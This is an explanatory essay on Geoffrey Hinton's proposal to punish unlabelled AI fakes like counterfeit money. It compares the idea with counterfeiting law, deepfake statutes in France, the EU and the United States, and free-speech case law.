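# Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to punish unlabelled AI fakes like counterfeit money

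## Hinton's case for treating unlabelled fakes like counterfeit money

On 9 May 2023, the American television programme *Amanpour and Company* broadcast an interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed that governments treat unlabelled AI fakes like counterfeit money. Hinton is a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. News that he had left Google to speak freely about the technology had broken only days earlier. The proposal takes up a few sentences of the transcript, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023).

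An AI fake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI that people could mistake for a recording of something real. A deepfake is an AI fake that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Hinton wanted to make labels compulsory, so that people would see or hear a notice that the material came from AI. Anyone who made an AI video without such a label would go to jail for ten years. He added that knowingly passing on fake money is also a serious offence, and he wanted "very similar regulations" for fake videos, voices and images. His proposal therefore covers both making an unlabelled fake and passing one to someone else as genuine, but he specified a prison term only for making one.

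Hinton argued that with so many fakes around, people would find it impossible to know what was true, and he saw no way to keep fakes from overwhelming everyone except a serious criminal penalty. He also said fake videos were so good at manipulating voters that unless all of them were marked, "we are going to lose democracy". When the interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, suggested that it was already too late, Hinton partly agreed, and cited the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's influence on the Brexit vote and the manipulation of Facebook around the 2016 American election. Those examples do little for his case, because they involve ordinary fake news from before AI video was any good, which a rule about AI labels would not have covered.

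Hinton had put the idea to the American senator Bernie Sanders the week before, and reported that Sanders liked it. He expected opposition from other politicians because some of them "would like to lose democracy". His main worry was that AI systems would become more intelligent than people and take control, but he thought this danger would be politically easier to address than fakes. He reasoned that no government wants to lose control to a machine, so rival powers might cooperate as they did to avoid nuclear war, whereas some people gain from fakes.

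A legislator would have to settle many details that Hinton left open. Read literally, "a video with A.I." covers a cartoon dragon that nobody would mistake for footage, though his talk of "fake" videos suggests that he meant only material that could fool someone. He did not say how much AI editing would count, or whether the offender would be the user or the company whose system made the video. He also did not mention intent to deceive. That last omission matters most, and comparing it with counterfeiting law would show whether it is as strange as it sounds.

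### What counterfeiting law punishes

Counterfeiting laws generally treat making false money, possessing it and passing it, which lawyers often call "uttering", as separate offences. In the United States, govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for each when the person intends to defraud. Buying or selling false notes carries the same maximum if the dealer intends someone to use them as genuine. In Canada, where Hinton lives, section 449 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) sets a maximum of 14 years for making or beginning to make counterfeit money, and the Government of Canada's 2018 text of section 450 sets the same maximum for possessing it. British law allows up to ten years for making, passing or holding a counterfeit with the intention that someone pass it as genuine.

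Hinton's ten years is therefore the British maximum, and below the other two. He spoke as if it were the usual sentence, but courts usually impose far less. The Canadian cases in Criminal Law Notebook's *Counterfeiting (Sentencing Cases)* include five months for eighteen $20 bills, 30 months for more than a million dollars in false American notes, and three years for $998,080 in Canadian ones. One entry reaches 14 years, for $65,000 in counterfeit traveller's cheques. The Quebec Court of Appeal, however, was satisfied after reviewing sentencing figures that light sentences had led many more counterfeiters to operate in Quebec.

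Counterfeiting law supports Hinton on intent more than one might expect. His offence, as he stated it, is complete once someone makes a fake video without a label, so a person who makes a convincing clip to amuse a friend and forgets the label would be guilty. Similarly, in Britain it is an offence to make a counterfeit note without lawful authority or excuse, even if the maker never meant anyone to spend it, though the maximum sentence is then two years instead of ten.

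The wording of the Canadian offence of making counterfeit money does not mention intent to deceive, and the courts have held that the related offence of possession does not require it either. Littlefield (2005) described two Supreme Court cases in *Prosecuting counterfeit bank-note offences*, a guide for Canadian prosecutors. In the first, from 1973, a coin dealer named Robinson had 146 false American dimes whose odd dating would have made genuine ones worth $100 to $800 each to collectors. He planned to sell them as curiosities and did not intend to spend them as dimes, but the court still held that they were counterfeit money. In the second, a woman named Duane had agreed to keep a package of false notes for a friend, decided to get rid of them, and was tearing them up around the time the police arrived. The court upheld her conviction in 1985 and said that the offence did not require an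 intention to use the notes as currency.

However, a maker must at least intend to make a counterfeit, as Healy (2002) advised prosecutors in *Counterfeit Canadian Bank Notes*. Littlefield also warned that the Criminal Code has two overlapping definitions of counterfeit money, "false paper money" and "forged bank-note", and that courts may well require proof of intent to deceive under the second. Section 457 of the Code also sets out a much milder offence of making anything in the likeness of a current banknote. It requires no bad intent, and prosecutors can use only the summary procedure for minor crimes.

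American law is the harshest on paper. Its core offences require intent to defraud, but another paragraph makes it a class B felony, the second most serious class, to print or photograph a likeness of a government security without official permission. That paragraph does not mention intent, and it raises free-speech problems. In 2001 Congress added a specific offence for digital images of money, the nearest thing in the statute to an AI video, and this offence does require intent to defraud. The govinfo text also directs the Treasury to ensure that businesses, hobbyists and the press can keep making legitimate electronic copies.

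So there is precedent for punishing a maker who meant no harm, but the precedents do not support a single ten-year offence for everyone. The British scheme is the most carefully graded of the three. A law that copied it would keep the long sentence for people who meant to deceive and set a much lower maximum for people who only left off the label.

Passing counterfeit money is different because the offence depends mainly on whether the person knew the money was fake. Hinton's second offence likewise applies only to someone who knows the item is fake. In Canada, the prosecution must prove this knowledge beyond reasonable doubt in counterfeiting cases. Healy noted that this often leads police and prosecutors to drop cases, especially when someone has a single note and claims to have received it innocently. Nearly everyone who forwards a fake video could also claim not to have known it was fake,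 and this would usually be true. An offence of knowingly passing AI fakes would therefore catch few people other than deliberate spreaders whose messages showed that they knew.

### The harm that everyone shares

The best argument for the comparison starts from the damage that false notes do to trust in real ones. Commerce depends on people being able to accept a $20 bill without investigating it. A shop that takes a false note bears the loss, since the Bank of Canada does not reimburse it. As Healy explained, customers then pay for that loss through higher prices, and confidence in the currency suffers at home and abroad. Judges have reasoned the same way at sentencing. In one case that the Bank of Canada (2014) summarised, the judge pointed out that counterfeits affect how willing businesses and the public are to accept money at all.

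A person shown in a deepfake can perhaps sue. But a fake video of a riot that never happened may show no real people, and the people it fools have lost nothing that a court could easily put a price on. It is even harder to sue over the loss of trust in genuine recordings. Once viewers know that convincing fakes are common, they have reason to doubt real footage, and a politician caught on camera can say the video is AI. Each fake adds a little to that doubt, which harms everyone who will ever need to prove something with a video. Private lawsuits compensate particular people. When damage is spread this thinly, the law usually makes the act a public offence, as it does with counterfeiting money.

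On 16 May 2023, a week after Hinton's interview, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same comparison in *The Atlantic*. He was writing about AI that poses as a person, in conversation as well as on screen. In the passages reproduced in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he argued that these "counterfeit people" threaten the trust on which democracy depends, and that the law should forbid both creating and "passing along" such fakes. Dennett relied less than Hinton on the honesty of makers. He called for a watermark, a built-in signal that software can detect, and for phones, computers and televisions that would interrupt a fake with a warning. He also wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermark, and wanted AI companies to be liable for misuse of their products.

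Dennett's model was the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that many modern photocopiers will not copy. The computer scientist Wadler (2023) called the proposal sensible in a blog post, *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, and quoted its modest claim that such measures have kept counterfeit money a mere nuisance for most people. The precedent is slightly awkward because central banks put the pattern on genuine notes, and copiers stop when they detect it. Dennett wanted the mark on fakes, and dishonest makers have good reason to leave it off. Marking real recordings would be a closer equivalent, and is nearer to the view Hinton had reached by October 2024.

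Some philosophers who discussed the essay on Daily Nous thought it conflicted with Dennett's own theory of mind, which allows us to treat a system as having beliefs whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. Others replied that Dennett had never equated such systems with persons. This dispute concerns chatbots, not videos. Another philosopher, Schliesser (2023), raised a more damaging objection in *Counterfeit digital persons*, questioning the history behind the comparison. Schliesser argued that counterfeit money mainly hurt the sovereign, who wanted to control the currency in which subjects paid taxes, and that it could even help trade when coins were scarce. Penalties fell in the nineteenth century as power moved to parliaments. Schliesser also warned that fear of deception can do damage if it leads governments to build a surveillance society.

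A reader, Tim Worstall, objected in a comment on the essay that counterfeiting used to involve two different crimes. Coins of base metal destroyed confidence, while good coins from an unlicensed mint only cost the king his fee. Schliesser called the point fair, and it preserves much of the analogy, because an AI fake that fools people resembles the base-metal coin. The worry about overreach remains, because a law that punished every unlabelled video, including those that fool nobody, would start to look like the ban on unlicensed minting, which protected the king's fee.

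### Where a video differs from a banknote

Only the Bank of Canada may issue Canadian notes, so a note made to look like the Bank's but issued by anyone else is false, regardless of what it depicts or why someone made it. Video has no sole lawful issuer, since anyone with a phone may make one. Every genuine banknote in a series also follows one design, so the Halton Regional Police Service, west of Toronto, can tell shopkeepers to look for repeated serial numbers or a peeling holographic strip. In court, a trained examiner's certificate can normally settle that a note is counterfeit.

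There is usually no original to compare with a video of an event that may not have happened. An investigator might use a detector, which is software that estimates whether material came from AI, or look for a provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file to show who or what made it and how it was changed. But a detector's estimate is weaker evidence than a certificate, and most files have no provenance record. Banks check notes as they come in and take the bad ones out of circulation, but nothing does the same for videos, so a fake can circulate for years.

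The harm from counterfeit money is also much more uniform than the harm from AI fakes. A false $20 bill takes $20 from whoever is left holding it, whatever the maker intended. An AI fake might be a forged confession on the eve of an election, or it might be a reconstruction in a history lesson or a joke that its whole audience understands. False banknotes have few honest uses, such as training cashiers. Hinton's answer is that honest makers can carry on if they label their fakes. That is reasonable for the history lesson but less so for satire, where the label may spoil the joke, and a maker who carelessly omits it would still face prison.

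In 2004 the Manitoba Court of Appeal considered whether the law on counterfeit money covers a forged cheque. A man had cashed a forged government cheque, and the police had charged him as though it were a banknote. Littlefield reported that the court rejected the charges. People accept money without regard to the character of whoever offers it, but cheques are not universally accepted and do not pass from hand to hand. A false cheque falls under the ordinary law of forgery, which carries up to ten years in prison and requires an intent that someone act on the document as genuine.

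A video works like cash when people believe it simply because it is footage, and like a cheque when they ask who posted it and whether a reputable outlet stands behind it. Hinton wanted to protect the first habit. The second is surely healthier now, and as that habit becomes more common, the comparison with forgery fits better. Treating unlabelled fakes as forgery would also allow the ten-year sentence Hinton wanted, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, which his proposal does not require. Most lawmakers who have acted on deepfakes have likewise preferred narrower offences to a general ban on unlabelled fakes.

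### "Film prop money" and the limits of a label

A case from Ontario suggests that labelling a fake is not a complete defence, though it should be if the offence is the missing label. In August 2025 the Halton police began investigating two public Instagram accounts that advertised fake Canadian currency. According to Halton Regional Police Service's *HRPS Project Mirage Takes Down Counterfeit Currency Ring* (2026), the accounts led to online shops that sold bundles of notes as "film prop money", took payment by credit card and shipped across Canada. Investigators linked the notes to frauds around Toronto and estimated sales at more than $60,000. On 31 March 2026 officers searched three homes and seized bundles of Canadian, Australian and euro notes, holographic strips and counterfeiting tools.

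CP24's *6 suspects from Toronto charged after allegedly selling counterfeit currency online* (2026) reported on 6 April that six people face charges, two of them only for drugs. The other four face counts of fraud over $5,000, uttering counterfeit money, and advertising and dealing in counterfeit money. Advertising and dealing carries up to five years in prison under section 460 of Canada's Criminal Code. The police have announced no convictions, so the case does not settle how a court would treat the "film prop" description, but it does show that police will lay counterfeiting charges despite it.

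The description told the buyer, who already knew, what the notes were, but the person at risk was the stranger who later accepted one. Even words printed on the note may fail to warn that person. Halton Regional Police Service's *Counterfeit Currency on the Rise in Halton*, which counts 92 reports of counterfeit notes in 2025, lists "Prop Money" and "For Motion Picture Use" among the warning signs, often printed within the holographic strip. Victims had mistaken notes like these for real ones, many of them in sales arranged through online marketplaces. Global News' *Fake Money* lists a similar case from Peterborough, Ontario, in 2024, in which a woman accepted a prop $50 bill.

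An Alberta judge reached the opposite result in March 2025. Police had found six items in a man's car that looked and felt like $50 bills, and charged him with possessing counterfeit money. The judge acquitted him because the evidence showed that they were very clearly Chinese knockoffs, according to CHAT News Today's *Alberta man accused of carrying fake money has case thrown out* (2025). The two cases are compatible if the test is whether the thing would fool the person who receives it. The Canadian rules on likenesses of banknotes fit this test. They contain no defence for a printed disclaimer, but they excuse a printed copy that is well under or over the true size and is also black-and-white or one-sided, because such a copy is hard to spend whatever is written on it.

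Under that test, a label on an AI fake would be a good defence if the audience could not miss it, but a poor one if the maker hid it in a caption or the last second of the clip. The test would also expose a gap between Hinton's two offences. A shop could sell convincing fake videos, each clearly labelled, to customers it knows will crop the label out, and it would commit neither offence because it labelled everything it made and passed nothing off as genuine. Counterfeiting law deals with the equivalent case through its offence of dealing, which in the American version applies to anyone who sells false notes intending that someone use them as real. Hinton's proposal would need a similar offence to cover the shop.

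## The narrower approach: punish harmful fakes and make companies label the rest

Most lawmakers who have acted on AI fakes reserve criminal law for fakes that injure someone and rely on labelling rules for the rest. These rules apply mainly to the companies that build or use AI systems, and a company that ignores them risks a fine.

The best argument for this approach is that whether a fake is labelled doesn't determine whether it hurts anyone. A sexual deepfake humiliates the person in it even if the words "made with AI" stay on screen throughout, yet under Hinton's rule alone its maker would have committed no offence, while someone who forgot to label a harmless joke would go to prison. Making companies responsible for labelling is also more practical, because the operator of an image generator can mark every file automatically, whereas the police would have to find careless users one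 by one.

### Two attempts to punish a missing label

France has an offence fairly close to the one Hinton proposes. Article 226-8 of its Penal Code long punished anyone who published a montage of a person's words or image without consent, unless it was obviously a montage or the publisher said so. The older text, reproduced in Académie de Versailles teaching material, set a maximum of one year in prison and a €15,000 fine. In May 2024 parliament extended the article to images and sound generated by an algorithm. It also replaced "publishing" with showing the material to the public or any third party, so sending a deepfake to one friend can be enough. The maximum rises to two years and €45,000 when the person uses an online service, as nearly everyone who shares a deepfake does.

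Like Hinton's offence, the article applies to everyone and does not mention intent to deceive. But it covers only fakes that use a real person's likeness or words without consent, and it punishes people for showing a fake to others, while Hinton would punish them for making it.

Labelling a fake is a defence, and the article is usually read as also exempting fakes that are obviously artificial. But it is loosely worded. Taken literally, it applies if the fake is not obvious *or* if nobody has declared it, which would include an obvious fake without a label. Some members of parliament evidently did not read it that way, because they tabled the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CS54* to make the declaration compulsory in every case. They never moved the amendment, so satirists whose fakes fool nobody can probably still leave them unlabelled.

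The American bill went further on labels and was more cautious about prison. Representative Yvette Clarke first proposed it in 2019 and revived it in September 2023. U.S. Congress' *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023) would have required anyone who made a deepfake for the internet to label it. A video with sound would have needed a spoken statement, a line of text along the bottom throughout, a link or icon, and built-in technology such as a provenance record. A voice recording would have needed a spoken notice at the start and, if it ran longer than two minutes, another in each two-minute stretch after that.

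Leaving out the label would not have been a crime in itself. The maker faced up to five years in prison only for knowingly leaving it out in one of four situations:

- the deepfake was sexual, and the maker meant to humiliate or harass the person shown;
- the maker meant to cause violence or conflict, or to interfere in an official proceeding such as an election, and the deepfake posed a credible threat of doing so;
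- the maker was committing fraud, false personation or identity theft;
- the maker was a foreign power or its agent, trying to influence an election or a policy debate, or doing something else it may not lawfully do.

In all other cases the maker risked a civil penalty of up to $150,000 per item, and the person shown could sue for damages. Parody and historical re-enactment were exempt if a reasonable viewer would not mistake them for the real thing. A maker who was unsure could ask the Attorney General for an opinion, due within 30 days, and rely on the answer. The bill set the same penalties for removing a label, so it would have covered customers who bought a labelled fake and cropped the label out.

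Clarke told ABC News that she wanted a baseline "so we can discern who is intending to harm us", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Bill would criminalize 'extremely harmful' online 'deepfakes'*. Although she agreed with Hinton that labels should be compulsory, her bill reserved prison for people with a harmful purpose or in a criminal setting. The bill never got out of committee, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead from 3 January 2025.

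### Offences built on harm

An open letter of 21 February 2024 asked governments to focus on harmful deepfakes. It called for laws against deepfake child pornography, and for criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or helps them spread. It also suggested requiring software developers and distributors to prevent their products from making harmful deepfakes, and holding them liable if their safeguards were too easy to get round. The letter's lead author was Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. The Hill's *Facebook whistleblower, AI godfather join hundreds calling for deepfake regulation* reported more than 400 signatories. The "AI godfather" is Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, not Hinton, who often gets the same nickname. Two days later the count had passed 850, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders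 Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024).

The letter defined deepfakes as AI-made voices, images or videos that are non-consensual, grossly misleading and realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. It is harsher than Hinton's proposal in that it would hold developers responsible for what their customers do. It is milder on individuals, because it would not punish someone for forgetting to label a harmless fake. The timing helps explain the emphasis on victims. In the previous month, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread widely, and voters in New Hampshire had received calls imitating President Biden's voice and urging them not to vote.

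At that time the United States had no federal law aimed at deepfakes. Congress has since passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Italy's 2025 offence requires that the fake cause someone unjust harm, and New Jersey's covers deepfakes made or shared to further another crime. South Korea bans deepfakes in election campaigning for the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labelled. Minnesota and California also passed election deepfake laws, which opponents have challenged in court. A broader American bill, the NO FAKES Act, would protect everyone's voice and likeness. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2026. In a statement from Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Senator Coons, one of the sponsors, called it the most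 advanced AI legislation before Congress.

The French law of May 2024 also created a separate offence for sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison and a €75,000 fine for sharing one online. Sharing one without the consent of the person shown is an offence even if it is labelled as fake.

Germany is now trying to catch up. On 7 October 2026 its cabinet adopted a bill on digital violence that would punish sexual deepfakes with up to two years in prison, or three for videos of rape. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Deepfake sexuel* (2026), the penalties are lower than the French ones but the bill is wider, because it covers making such a fake as well as sharing it, and would also punish non-sexual fakes that damage someone's reputation. Some German lawyers fear this last offence could reach political satire despite an exception, while other critics think the bill focuses too much on sexual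 images. The bill still needed parliament's approval when the cabinet adopted it.

In France, the narrower laws have produced results in cases about deepfakes of real people, but not yet reliably, even for the victims they serve best. In 2025 a court found a 20-year-old man guilty in a case about deepfakes of girls in Normandy. France 3 Normandie's *Ce que l'on sait sur l'affaire des 'deepfakes'* (2025) noted that he had been involved in a similar blackmail case in 2021 and had received only a formal warning. In July 2026 the actor Denis Podalydès won a first court ruling over an AI copy of his voice (Krug, *Denis Podalydès*, *Le Monde*, 2026). The YouTuber who had used the voice was anonymous, and anonymity is a weakness for any criminal law in this area, including Hinton's. Centre Hubertine Auclert, a French centre for gender equality, thinks that the authorities still need to apply the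 2024 offence more firmly, and that many professionals who support victims know little about the legal remedies.

### Labelling duties for companies

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed labelling rules. Article 50 requires providers, who supply AI systems, to build a machine-readable mark into the images, video, sound and text that their systems generate. Deployers, who use AI systems for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, must tell people when they show them a deepfake. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and India introduced labelling rules in 2026.

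The EU's definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual one. It covers AI content that resembles existing objects, places or events as well as people, provided it would falsely appear authentic. The deployer's intention to deceive is irrelevant, according to the law firm Covington's account of the European Commission's draft guidelines. Hinton also treats intention as irrelevant, but that position is easier to defend when the penalty is a fine. The Act partly solves the problem of labels ruining jokes by letting deployers disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works in a way that does not spoil the work, according to Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*.

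Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS says the delay did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes. The amendment also banned AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with a transition period until 2 December. That ban comes close to what the open letter asked of developers.

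A company that breaches article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Nobody has to label material, including fakes, published before the rules began. No fine under article 50 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The lack of known fines is weak evidence of how strict regulators will be, because the rules were only four months old and the marking duty had only just begun to apply to older systems.

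| Rule | Who must comply | What breaks it | Is a label enough? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's proposal | Anyone who makes an AI fake | No label | Yes | Ten years in prison |
| France, article 226-8 | Anyone who shows a deepfake to others | No consent, and the fake is neither obvious nor declared | Yes | Two years and €45,000 (online) |
| France, sexual deepfakes | Anyone who shares one | No consent | No | Three years and €75,000 (online) |
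| DEEPFAKES Accountability Act (never passed) | Anyone who makes a deepfake for the internet | No label; prison only in four harmful situations | Yes, unless another law forbids the fake | Five years, or a civil penalty of $150,000 |
| EU, disclosure | Deployers | Showing a deepfake without telling people | Yes | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, marking | Providers | Output without a machine-readable mark | No, software must be able to detect the mark | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

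### A flood that never happened

Suppose a man in a French river town uses AI to make a video of floodwater pouring through the main street. The video shows no real person. He posts it on his personal account without a label, and neighbours think it is real. One of them later learns that it is fake and then forwards it.

Under Hinton's rule, the man goes to prison for ten years, even if he meant the video as a joke and nobody panicked. The neighbour has also committed an offence by knowingly passing on a fake.

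Article 226-8 does not apply, because the video uses nobody's image or words. The American bill would not have covered it for the same reason, and the open letter's definition fits it badly, since the man had nobody to ask for consent.

The EU rule comes closer to covering this case, because its wide definition of a deepfake can include a false flood in a real town, but the man is not a deployer. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* gives a nearly identical example, in which a private individual who generates deepfakes and spreads them on social media falls outside the Act because the activity is personal. He loses that exemption if the activity brings him an economic benefit, so someone who posts fake disasters for advertising money may well have to disclose them. The neighbour is free to forward the video, because people who only pass on AI content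 made by others are not deployers either, according to William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. The Commission does encourage them to leave any marks and labels in place.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 were stricter. According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, they would have required a label on privately made content that "can influence political opinion" once someone spread it on social platforms. A flood video that blamed the mayor for neglecting the dykes might have met that test. As things stand, the only duty falls on the provider of the AI system, which must put a machine-readable mark in the file. Software may detect this mark, but the neighbours cannot see it.

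French prosecutors could still charge the man with other offences, which the Ministère de la Justice sets out for them in *L’appréhension judiciaire de la lutte contre les manipulations de l’information* (2026). Making people believe in a disaster to call out the emergency services needlessly carries up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. If the video kept people away from the polls, he could face a year in prison and a €15,000 fine under the electoral code. Neither offence covers a prank with no such purpose or effect.

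The best fit is article 27 of the 1881 press law, which punishes publishing false news in bad faith if it disturbs the public peace or is likely to. In 2000 a court in Nanterre convicted a journalist who had hired extras to stage an attack on police officers. His report so alarmed people in a recognisable town that the town hall had to respond urgently to calm them. A fake flood could easily cause similar alarm, and the man knew it was false. The maximum penalty is a €45,000 fine, with no prison term.

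But Article 27 is hard to use. The authorities normally have only three months to start a case, and if prosecutors charge the wrong press offence, the court must acquit because it cannot substitute the right one. Prosecutors must also prove that the man knew the news was false, and the ministry advises restraint because of the right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. The neighbour would be harder still to punish. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Ukraine for convicting a man who had handed out eight copies of a fake newspaper announcing the president's death. It did so partly because he had not written the paper himself.

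Defenders of the narrower approach can reasonably accept this result, because a prison sentence would be out of proportion if nobody was much worse off. France can fine the man if the video causes alarm, and imprison him if he meant to send fire engines to a dry street. But this defence doesn't account for the shared loss of trust, which Hinton's comparison with money captures best. The neighbours will be slower to believe the next flood video, which may be real. The EU's one rule that does not require proof of harm doesn't cover private individuals. Extending its duty to disclose to private people who post realistic AI footage of disasters, with a small fine for breaking it, would deal with the flood video without a ten-year sentence.

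## The free-speech objection

In the United States, even a small fine for posting an unlabelled flood video might be unconstitutional. Hinton's proposal is much harsher, and the objection is that it would punish people for what they publish, whether or not they have hurt or even fooled anyone. It would apply to fraudsters, but also to a film-maker who recreates a lost speech, an artist who invents a war photograph, and a teenager who makes a picture of a friend on the moon.

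The offence would also require people to add words to their own work. Many jokes depend on the audience briefly believing a clip before noticing that it is absurd, and a label prevents them from believing it.

Officials might also abuse the law. So many people would forget the label that the police could charge only a few of them, and a government might well pick its critics. The usual example is Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advert, in which she calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying it was one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a member of Harris's party, responded that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck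 by Judge*. In September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

### What American courts ask

American courts usually apply a test called strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would achieve the same purpose, and most laws fail this test. Courts generally apply it also to laws that make people say something, even something true, though they are more lenient about commercial advertising and about disclosing who paid for a campaign.

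Rules that limit only the time, place or manner of speech face an easier test. They must apply regardless of content, serve a significant interest and leave people other good ways to communicate. Hinton's rule resembles these rules in that it would apply to every subject and opinion. But a court would have to decide whether a video looks like a real recording, which is arguably a judgment about content, and the maker would have to add a message.

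### Banknotes on a magazine cover

The Supreme Court has already applied these tests to pictures of money. The American ban on photographing banknotes dates from the Civil War. In 1958 Congress made an exception for illustrations in publications, provided they served an educational, historical, newsworthy or collecting purpose, were black-and-white, and were either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real size.

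In February 1981, the cover of *Sports Illustrated* showed a colour picture of $100 bills pouring into a basketball hoop. A Secret Service agent told the publisher, Time, that the cover was illegal and that the agency would have to seize the plates. Time sued. In *Regan v. Time, Inc.* (1984), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the law's limit on the purposes for which money could be pictured, because officials cannot decide whether a picture is newsworthy without judging its message.

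Five justices upheld the limits on size and colour. Justice White wrote that officials could enforce them without considering the message, and that Time remained free to express any view about money. The size limit kept pictures from deceiving "the unwary and inattentive". The colour limit made it harder for counterfeiters to get colour negatives, or to claim an innocent reason for having them. Time objected that the colour limit also covered pictures that could not fool anyone, but White replied that a rule about the manner of expression need not be the least restrictive one.

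The case suggests that a marking rule has the best chance if it works like the size limit, with one standard mark for every AI fake, whatever its subject. It also suggests that an exemption for "newsworthy" or "educational" fakes, which a legislator might add to soften the rule, could make it more vulnerable.

However, a label adds words to a picture, while shrinking a picture of a banknote does not. The government was also protecting its own currency design, under a constitutional clause that expressly lets Congress punish counterfeiting. A watermark is more like the size limit than a visible label is, because viewers still see the film its maker intended. But it warns them only if their devices check for it. Justice Brennan, who would have struck down the whole scheme, objected that it made pictures of money a crime even without unlawful intent or any risk of fraud, and the same objection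 could be made to Hinton's proposal.

### False statements without a victim

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects plain lies. Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, had broken a federal law against falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor. Six justices struck down the law. Four of them held that statements do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are false, and suggested that the government could publish a list of genuine recipients instead. The other two applied a less strict test, but noted that laws against lying usually require proof of specific harm.

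The government had argued that false claims to medals dilute the value of real ones, much as counterfeit notes reduce trust in real money. The four justices accepted that protecting the medals mattered, but saw no evidence that lies like Alvarez's made the public think less of the medals. Anyone defending Hinton's rule as a way to protect shared trust would face a similar demand for evidence. Their best answer is that the rule would not ban any lie outright, since the maker could publish the same video with a label.

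*Alvarez* left the laws on fraud, perjury and impersonating officials intact, and opponents of new offences often say that these are enough. They are largely right about fakes with an identifiable victim. Someone who clones a voice to empty a bank account commits fraud whether or not the recording carries a label. But such laws do little about fakes without an identifiable victim, such as the flood video. In 2013 Congress replaced the medal law with one that punishes only people who lie to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. Narrowing Hinton's offence in a similar way would probably make it constitutional, but it would then add little to fraud law.

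Canadian law is more flexible, though it also protects lies. In *R. v. Zundel* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada voted four to three to strike down the offence of spreading false news. Ernst Zündel had published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The offence carried up to two years in prison, and prosecutors had to prove that he knew the statements were false and that they were likely to injure a public interest. The majority held that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects even deliberate falsehoods, and that the term "public interest" was so vague that the offence threatened much legitimate speech.

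Hinton's offence is clearer than the one struck down in *Zundel*, but its maximum sentence is five times as long and it does not require harm. The Charter allows reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them. The majority in *Zundel* could find no pressing purpose behind an offence with medieval origins, but a parliament that passed a labelling law today could state its purpose and offer evidence for it. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the offence of promoting hatred two years before *Zundel*, so a labelling law with a modest penalty might well survive in Canada even if it failed in the United States.

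### Labels on parody

AB 2839, one of the laws Newsom signed, let people sue over election deepfakes but carried no prison sentence. It covered realistic fakes of candidates, officials and voting equipment that were likely to hurt a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue, even over a repost. Satirists could publish these fakes only if they labelled them as manipulated for satire or parody.

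Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked the law in October 2024, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Fortune, 2024). In his final ruling on 29 August 2025, he accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and that the state has a compelling interest in honest elections (*Kohls v. Bonta*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). But he found that the law singled out certain topics, punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, and treated satirists more strictly than candidates and broadcasters. He also found it too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might win some voters and lose others, so its maker couldn't know whether it was "likely to harm" the campaign.

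Mendez thought California had less restrictive options. Victims could sue for defamation, and the state could pass a narrower law against lies about when and where to vote, or rely on fact-checking. The state's expert replied that fakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up, while the other side's expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. The existence of Community Notes does not show that corrections reach the people who saw the fake. But California had the burden of proof, and Mendez found that it had not met it.

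The labelling requirement for parody also failed. The label had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Supporters of labels reply that a label leaves the message free to circulate. Janet Ellis, a state senator who sponsored a similar law in Montana, said that it "just requires disclosure", according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. This is a good answer for deceptive attack adverts, which lose only their power to deceive, but a poor one for satire that depends on appearing serious.

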